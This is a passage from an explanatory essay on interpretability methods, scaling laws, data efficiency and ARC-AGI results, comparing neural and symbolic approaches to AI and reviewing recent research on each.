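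The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, and they worked on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given only the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

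The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Its experiment is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a property for which labeled examples exist. It is less clear evidence about SAEs in general, because it also relied on the assumption that classifiers built from a few concepts generalize better, and Smith and colleagues became less sure of that. The SAEs did help them notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, though they thought they could have found this without SAEs, given more time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to look for spurious correlations and poor-quality data, and got similar results from simple baselines.

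Smith and colleagues remained hopeful that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help with audits, in which investigators search a model for a problem they cannot name in advance. A linear probe is of little use in an audit because it needs labeled examples of the problem. An SAE instead gives investigators a ready-made list of features to examine. But Karvonen and colleagues later found that such tools did not help an AI investigator, which weakens the case for this hope.

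Another possible use is steering, which means making a model write about a chosen concept or behave in a chosen way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. A fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores badly if the instruction was to write a pasta recipe.

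Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive. They also did worse at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods was among the simplest. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction.

Jørgensen and Hansen answer part of this criticism. They suspected that many SAE features had the wrong labels, so they looked for features that matched each topic using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had already tagged with topics such as "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while Wu and colleagues had used one for all of them. With these changes, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but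 still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They are right, but anyone who wants to control a model will use whatever works best. The improvement also required labeled data, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find features without it.

Better SAEs might do better on all these tasks, but the benchmarks that developers use to improve them are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection. Scores on two of its measures could get worse the longer an SAE trained. One of the two is meant to test whether SAE features can remove a spurious correlation from a classifier. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, training each from three random starting points, only 7 of 34 measures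 reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction. On several others, each set of starting points produced a different winner, so the result of a single comparison would mostly reflect chance. The unfavorable comparisons with linear probes and prompting still stand, because they measured performance on the task itself, but some reported improvements in SAE design may not be real.

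### The dispute over superposition

Researchers could study the neurons directly, without SAEs, if networks were less tangled than they thought. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued for this in October 2026. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that people can understand networks.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes evidence from earlier work with Chris Olah. In 2019, the two found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example of the right kind.

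The more important evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata added ordinary architectural improvements from later research, kept the model size and data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition explained why neurons are hard to interpret, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata reports that they instead learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

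For language models the evidence is more tentative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. Around 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the figures are not directly comparable because both the models and the tools changed. The result also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this growth into neighboring meanings *recursive generalization* and counts it as orderly, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

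A companion paper from Goodfire reports more systematic measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of what these neurons do therefore seems to happen when they fire strongly, which is also when they are easiest to describe. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron the team examined, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions were any use:

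- A model that read only the description could tell, with 95% accuracy, passages where the neuron fired from random text.
- Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Activity simulated from the description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, recovered 73% of the damage that the researchers considered recoverable.
- The descriptions were good enough to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

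These are much better tests than looking at a few examples and choosing a label. The comparison with random text is still easy, because a passage about Colorado has little in common with a random one. Telling Colorado from Utah would be a harder and more informative test of the description. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

The Goodfire results weaken the case for superposition but do not settle it. Neurons with several meanings do not prove superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways they can arise, for example when a network stores features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Readable neurons do not rule superposition out either, since a network could spread rare features thinly across many weakly active neurons. Removing those weak activations would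 raise the average loss only slightly, even if the model lost abilities it rarely uses.

The Goodfire work on language models also covers only neurons. Language models pass information between layers through a shared channel, the residual stream, whose individual numbers have no meaning on their own. To interpret it, researchers still have to look for directions, with SAEs or another method.

### Symbols inside neural networks

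Other researchers have tried to show that parts of a network carry out procedures a person could have written down. The strictest test is to replace the neural calculation with the written procedure and measure how much worse the model performs.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced part of the computation in attention heads with Python programs. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words available to it, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. The programs calculate the weights, while the neural network still computes the information that the head moves. To write the programs, the researchers recorded each head's weights on simple stories and asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for code that would produce similar weights from the text alone. The whole library cost about $150.

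Each program's score is the overlap between its weights and the head's real weights, divided by the total that the two sets cover together. If the head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives them 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head scored 79% on average in Llama-3B, the largest model tested. The main results give averages of 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, but an appendix gives 61% and 67%. BERT, which uses later words as well as earlier ones, was much harder to match.

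Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with programs, starting with the best match. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up until they had replaced 30 to 40%. But many of the best-matched heads mostly attend to the first word of the text, and a model may work nearly as well without them. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did. In GPT-2, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy up to about half of the heads. Replacement clearly beat deletion on perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, so the programs capture something that those models use. The claim that programs explain 30 to 40% of heads is still too strong, because deleting the heads often preserved question-answering accuracy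 just as well.

McCoy and colleagues looked for symbolic structure in the activations themselves. A model could not understand a sentence by adding up vectors for its words, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. They propose that networks combine each word, or *filler*, with its *role* in the sentence:

activations = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for a filler, and each r is a vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b convert the total into the network's coordinates. In a small example that ignores the verb, let "cats" be 2, "dogs" 3, the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). "Cats chase dogs" gives 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), and "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 2).

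McCoy and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with six kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. People specified the possible roles, and training found the vectors that came closest to the model's own activations. At every layer, the researchers then replaced the model's activations for the varying part of the input with the equation's output, and let the model produce its answer. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

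They could also edit one part of the structure. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 inside the model changed its answer from −14 to −34. In a sentence about economists who stopped polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time.

To check whether the equation had just stored a separate vector for every combination of word and role, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when they fitted it. On all the tasks except arithmetic, it still handled the missing combinations much better than it could have without a systematic way of combining words and roles.

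Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network of associations might understand "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". GPT-OSS is relevant to this argument because it seems to have learned something close to a symbolic system, although nobody built one in. McCoy and colleagues think the match is only approximate, and note that networks often still fail when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar role. They suggest that a network may learn well-organized representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

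The equation also explains less than the accuracy figures suggest, because it describes how the model stores a problem but not how it forms that representation or uses it to work out the answer. The tasks followed fixed templates, so researchers knew in advance which roles to look for. Nobody has a list of such roles for an open-ended conversation. Even these six tasks took more than 3,000 hours of processor time.

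### How much of a frontier model these methods explain

Researchers can currently explain only a small part of what a frontier model does. They can often say what a neuron or feature responds to, and sometimes trace how a model handles a narrow task, but they cannot reliably work out what produced an unfamiliar behavior, such as a long mathematical proof or a decision to ignore an instruction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warns that it may widen as models grow.

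A network's size may not be the main obstacle to reading it. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and AI agents can write neuron descriptions far faster than people can. But describing every neuron would not explain a behavior that depends on thousands of them acting together. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from open-weight models much smaller than the strongest commercial models, whose weights outside researchers cannot examine.

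## Why deep learning needs so much data

An untrained network could become almost any function of its inputs, and only the training examples narrow down which one. A learner that starts with fewer possibilities needs fewer examples. Learning theory quantifies this relationship for simple rules.

### What prior knowledge is worth

Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from 100 yes-or-no properties, such as "has white gills" or "grows on wood". It considers only conjunctions, meaning rules like "poisonous if it has white gills AND does not grow on wood", and picks any rule that gets every training example right. If one of the possible rules is correct, this many examples are enough:

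m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

- m is the number of training examples, drawn at random from the same source as the later cases.
- |H| is the number of rules the program considers, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- ε is the highest acceptable error rate.
- δ is the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample leads to a rule with a higher error rate than ε.

A rule with an error rate above ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of getting all m random examples right, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule among the |H| candidates gets them all right is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

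A rule can require each of the 100 properties to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3^100 rules. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound is (109.9 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 11,450 examples. If an expert can name the only five properties that might matter, there are 3^5 = 243 rules and the bound falls to about 1,010 examples. If the expert knows that at most five properties matter but not which ones, the bound is about 2,620 examples.

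Some networks have prior knowledge built into their structure. Marcus gives the example of convolution, which lets an image network recognize an object anywhere in the picture without learning it separately for each position. Convolution does not do the same for new viewpoints. Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer whom Marcus quotes, warned that covering those with labeled examples could take exponentially more data.

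The bound does not explain why large networks work as well as they do. The digit network is small, with 79,400 weights, but at 32 bits per weight it has 2^2,540,800 possible settings. To guarantee an error rate of 5%, the bound requires about 35 million images. In practice, networks of this size get error rates below 5% after training on the standard set of 60,000. This doesn't contradict the bound, which has to hold for every rule that fits the examples, including the worst. Such bad rules exist, because networks can also memorize shuffled labels, as they did in Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps. Training on real labels tends to find much better rules, and researchers have not agreed on why. One suggestion is that gradient descent favors simple functions.

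### How quickly the returns shrink

Since theory gives no useful number for large networks, researchers measure what more data achieves. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarized the results in a formula now called the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

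L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. The last term, B/D^β, is the part of the loss caused by limited data, and halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

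Hoffmann and colleagues gave β as 0.28, which means about 12 times as much data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the formula with these constants fitted them badly. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had worsened the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues' new fit put β at about 0.37. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) confirmed that value, but got a higher average after fitting each model size separately.

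| Fit | β | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.28 | 11.9 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.2849 | 11.4 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3658 | 6.7 times |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, all sizes together | 0.3672 | 6.6 times |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, average over separate sizes | 0.41 | 5.4 times |

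Even by Besiroglu and colleagues' more favorable fit, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need 6.7 trillion to halve the data term and about 44 trillion to halve it again.

The formula is much less reliable for forecasting models far larger than those researchers measured. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest amount of compute in each set, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit, but better fitting would not remove all of it. On an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed 75-fold.

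The formula also assumes that the model reads each text only once. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the formula does not distinguish new examples from repeated ones and cannot represent overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and gets worse on new ones. Overfitting is a problem when data are scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited their models to 200 million tokens and found that, with ordinary training settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They estimate that with different methods and unlimited compute, a model could reach the same loss on about a fifth of the data. So some of the need for data comes from training methods that developers designed to save compute when text was plentiful.

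### What a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than leading language models are trained on. They hear 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so even 10 trillion tokens are about 80,000 times as much as 100 million words. A child who heard 30,000 words a day, the rate assumed in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), would need about 730,000 years to hear that much.

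The comparison is unfair to the models. A child who hears "dog" can usually see the dog, and can throw it a ball and watch what happens. Evolution has also shaped the child's brain, which may rule out many possibilities in advance, as the expert does with most mushroom properties. Warstadt and colleagues list sensory input, interaction and innate biases as possible reasons why children learn so efficiently, but nobody knows how much each contributes. Vision can't be essential, since children who are blind from birth also learn to talk. A large model also learns much that no child does, including programming languages and case law.

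A fairer test gives a model only as many words as a child hears. Warstadt and colleagues ran a 2023 competition that limited models to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. On the organizers' tests of grammar and language understanding, the best entries beat Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words. Unlike children, though, the models could reread their text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that small models of this kind usually make 3 to 10 passes over text that an infant would hear once.

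Learning about the world seems to take more text than learning grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. The models improved acceptably on grammar with more data, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. Children presumably get much of that knowledge from looking and doing, which transcripts leave out.

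Children also seem to get better at learning as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, modeled this using parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. In small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ stayed close to 1.

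Better learning may not explain all of the acceleration, because children's memory and pronunciation improve over the same period and the reports cover only what children say. But the result suggests why the gap is so large. Language models can learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, though Frank notes that this ability typically appears only after a model has been trained on far more language than any child hears.

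### Why coverage matters as well as quantity

Counting words or images ignores differences in how useful the examples are. Marcus's networks for copying binary numbers returned 14 when given 15 because their training set contained only even numbers. More even numbers would not have helped, and first training the network on odd numbers in a different context did not help either. The sample-size bound covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples, which here means even numbers. Such a network could easily satisfy the bound and copy every new even number correctly.

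More varied data can help even when the amount of data stays the same. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained models on 100,000 words of speech recorded in varying numbers of children's homes. Models trained on speech from more homes were better at predicting new speech from the whole group, but showed no clear improvement in grammar.

More data of the wrong kind can even be harmful. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight large tables, increasing the training set from 10,000 rows to a maximum of about ten million. In one task, the models learned to predict flight delays from 2016–2022 data and were tested on flights from 2024. More data usually helped. But on several tasks, once the training set reached about a million rows, neural networks kept improving on cases like those in training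 while getting worse on cases from different conditions. This happened when the researchers chose the networks' settings using data that resembled the training set. When they used data closer to the test conditions, performance generally held steady or improved. Models built from decision trees were less affected.

The most common coverage problem for language models is that some facts rarely appear in the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The language model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) found a similar pattern in models trained on images and captions.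 Each tenfold increase in how often a concept appeared in training raised accuracy on it by roughly the same amount.

Those models are now old, and current chatbots can look up many rare facts online, but the arithmetic still applies to whatever a model has to learn in training. If a fact appears once in every 10 billion tokens and a model must see it 1,000 times to learn it, the model needs 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. A fact ten times rarer requires 100 trillion. Finding or writing documents about the missing subject is far cheaper than collecting more of everything. Developers can't always do this for rare events such as unusual road accidents, which they may not think of in advance.

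### How much human text is left

In 2022 Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that AI developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Their organization, Epoch AI, later revised the forecast in *Will we run out of data?*, which puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that developers will exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. The forecast changed because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once.

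When the text runs out depends partly on business decisions. Companies often train a small model on more text than is optimal for its training budget, because small models are cheaper to run. If they use five times the optimal amount, Epoch AI expects the text to run out by 2027. At 100 times, it would have run out by 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the range of 2026 to 2032, and adds that some leading researchers believe good text has already run out. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets.

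Adding data also brings diminishing returns. Under the 2024 fit of the scaling law, going from 1 trillion tokens to all 300 trillion would cut the data term only to about an eighth. New writing will not keep up with demand. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for initial training quadruples. Some languages have much less text. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

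Training on the same text more than once can stretch a limited supply of data, but only up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that repeating text for up to about four passes works almost as well as using fresh text, and that further passes stop helping at around 40. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the four-pass rule holds only for medium-sized models, with around 3 billion weights, and that larger models should repeat their data less.

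Developers can also train models on text written by AI systems, called synthetic data. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well mainly when they were small or had a narrow task. Many developers now use some synthetic text unintentionally, because AI has produced about half of new online content since early 2025, according to an estimate that Stanford HAI cites. Synthetic data works better in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behavior and reasoning.

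Part of that stage is reinforcement learning, which depends more on problems than on text. The model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model may need a huge number of attempts, so it learns less efficiently than a child does. But the attempts require only compute, and developers can generate new problems automatically. For skills whose answers a program can check, the supply of human text therefore matters much less than it did when Epoch AI made its forecast. Such practice cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded, such as how patients respond to a new drug.

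## Methods for learning from less data

A pretrained language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which is deep learning's best answer to the complaint that it needs too much data. Suppose an employee of a shop that files customer messages under its own codes shows a chatbot three filed messages, "The vase arrived in pieces" under Q7, "Where is my parcel?" under K2 and "The lid was cracked" under Q7. The employee then asks where "My order is a week late" belongs. Any current chatbot should answer K2. A network with random starting weights could learn almost nothing from the three messages, because it would have had no training on the word "late".

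Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model's weights stay the same, and the examples affect only the activations from which it calculates the next word. Three examples are enough because the model already distinguishes damage from delay, so they only have to show which code goes with each. Pretraining narrows the possibilities in advance, as the expert does in the mushroom example, but the knowledge comes from trillions of words of text.

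In-context learning therefore shifts the need for data from the new task to pretraining. This saves the shop a lot of work, and millions of other users benefit from the same pretraining. But the total amount of data is no smaller, and a few examples help much less when the pretraining data contain nothing similar, as with readings from a new kind of sensor.

### Pretraining on artificial tables

TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, is a clear example of this trade because its pretraining data are easy to describe. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain the procedure:

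1. A program draws a random causal model, in which each variable depends on its causes plus some noise.
2. The program generates a table from that model and hides the answers in some of the rows.
3. The network reads the complete rows and assigns probabilities to the possible hidden answers.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer.

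TabPFN is a neural network trained on about 130 million artificial tables. A hospital can give it a table of a few hundred patients as context and get predictions for new patients without further training. Its developers reported that it beat the leading methods based on decision trees, long the best choice for tables, on more than 50 benchmark datasets.

Zhang and colleagues tested TabPFN on five real datasets with numerical outcomes. To simulate scarce labels, they kept the outcomes for at most a tenth of the rows, used TabPFN to fill in the rest, and then estimated how the outcome depended on each column. After they corrected for bias, the mean squared error of these estimates, measured against a fit to the full data, was 57 to 83% lower than with the labeled rows alone. On five datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, filling in TabPFN's single most likely answer often made the estimates worse,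 but filling in its probabilities improved them every time.

TabPFN's developers built in prior knowledge, as advocates of hybrids recommend, but they put it into the training data instead of a symbolic component. They assumed that tables come from networks of causes and effects, and generated training tables on that basis. This works because a short program can generate plausible tables in any quantity, though nobody can write such a program for conversations.

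### Getting more out of the same text

Developers can also reduce the amount of text needed for pretraining itself. Kim and colleagues estimated that a language model could reach the same loss with about a fifth as much text by combining larger models and repeated passes over the text with two old techniques. One is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step and makes memorizing harder. It worked best at about 30 times the usual strength. The other is ensembling, or training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Running several models takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a single model to imitate the ensemble. This model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the benefit.

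This method is purely neural, and the experiment measured the limit directly, as the loss for a given amount of text. The method requires much more computation, and the fivefold saving is extrapolated from experiments on very little text.

Later rounds of BabyLM, the competition on child-sized amounts of text, have produced similar evidence. In 2024 the best entry, GPT-BERT, trained one network on two tasks, predicting the next word and filling in blanked-out words. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and for 2025 the organizers capped training at ten passes over the text. No 2024 entry that learned from both images and text beat the organizers' baselines. This is a little surprising, since sight is often used to explain why children need so few words, but it may only show that researchers have not yet found a good way to combine images and text.

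### Learning a new rule from a few examples

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is a series of tests of how well a system learns new rules. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule. Most people can solve most of them, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, usually combine two or more rules.

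OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize foundation result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware. The winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

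ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a list of allowed actions, but no rules and no goal. The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many people take on their first try, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs in a new game, which is close to data efficiency. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

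Later scores depend heavily on the test setup. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, a "provider adapter", keeps the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
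| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to reconstruct the game from its notes, so the standard ARC-AGI-3 score partly measures note-taking. Earlier models had the same problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history.

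These results have made the claim that deep learning cannot learn a new rule from a few examples largely outdated. They are weaker evidence about the total need for data, because the models were pretrained on vast amounts of it and developers can add practice on similar puzzles. NVARC, the winning contest entry of 2025, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. The computation is also expensive, at about $26,000 and $19,000 for GPT-6 Astra's two results in the table.

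It is harder to say whether these results favor neural networks or hybrids. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, but asked how robust the ability is and complained that little is known about how the system works. The observation supports Marcus's view that explicit symbols help with unfamiliar problems, but it gives less support to the view that engineers have to supply them, because Astra seems to have developed this shorthand by itself.

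Zeng and colleagues supplied some structure. Their system, Schema, makes a language model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it. The comparison somewhat favors Schema, which used a higher effort setting to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Some of the gain probably also came from better memory, given what OpenAI found. Still, the model did far better with a program to reason in, with no change to its weights. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish, without being required to write a program.

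Program writing remains useful on small budgets. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which copies of an open-weight model write and test programs that transform the grids. On the public leaderboards, Frieder's best entries scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so the scores do not show how much the programs contributed.

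### Solving ARC without a large model

Small networks trained only for ARC give a better idea of how much deep learning can learn from little data. The best known is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny recursive model, which has only about 7 million weights and won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. The network keeps a draft answer and a separate list of numbers as working memory. It updates the memory several times from the puzzle and the draft, then updates the draft from the memory, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Reusing the same few layers lets it do many steps of computation without having many weights to fit. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

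The recursion may not be essential. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got 44% and 7% with a small transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Vakde trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not their answers. By December 2026, according to Faisal, a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A network trained from scratch doesn't start from a pretrained model, but it may still have learned from a large supply of artificial puzzles.

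Case and Danger went further and removed the neural network. Their system, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts from candidate programs, changes and recombines them, and keeps the ones that best balance accuracy against length. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search, using ideas such as movement, counting and sameness.

AlexNot can learn from so few examples because it prefers short programs. Suppose a puzzle has three output grids of 100 cells, and each cell is one of ten colors. There are 10^300 possible sets of outputs, but only about a million programs that fit in 20 bits. If one of those programs reproduces all three grids exactly, it is very unlikely to have done so by luck.

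AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public set, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores on the private set in 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. The comparison favors AlexNot somewhat, because anyone writing pattern detectors can study the public puzzles but not the private ones.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, which they describe as purely neural, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods together beat either alone. However, NVARC's winning 24.03% came from the private set, so the 7.5-point difference does not cleanly measure what AlexNot added. Two different neural solvers might also do better together than separately, so the experiment would be more convincing if it compared AlexNot with a second neural solver as NVARC's partner.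 For now, AlexNot's main advantages are its tiny cost and a program that people can read. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

### The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner

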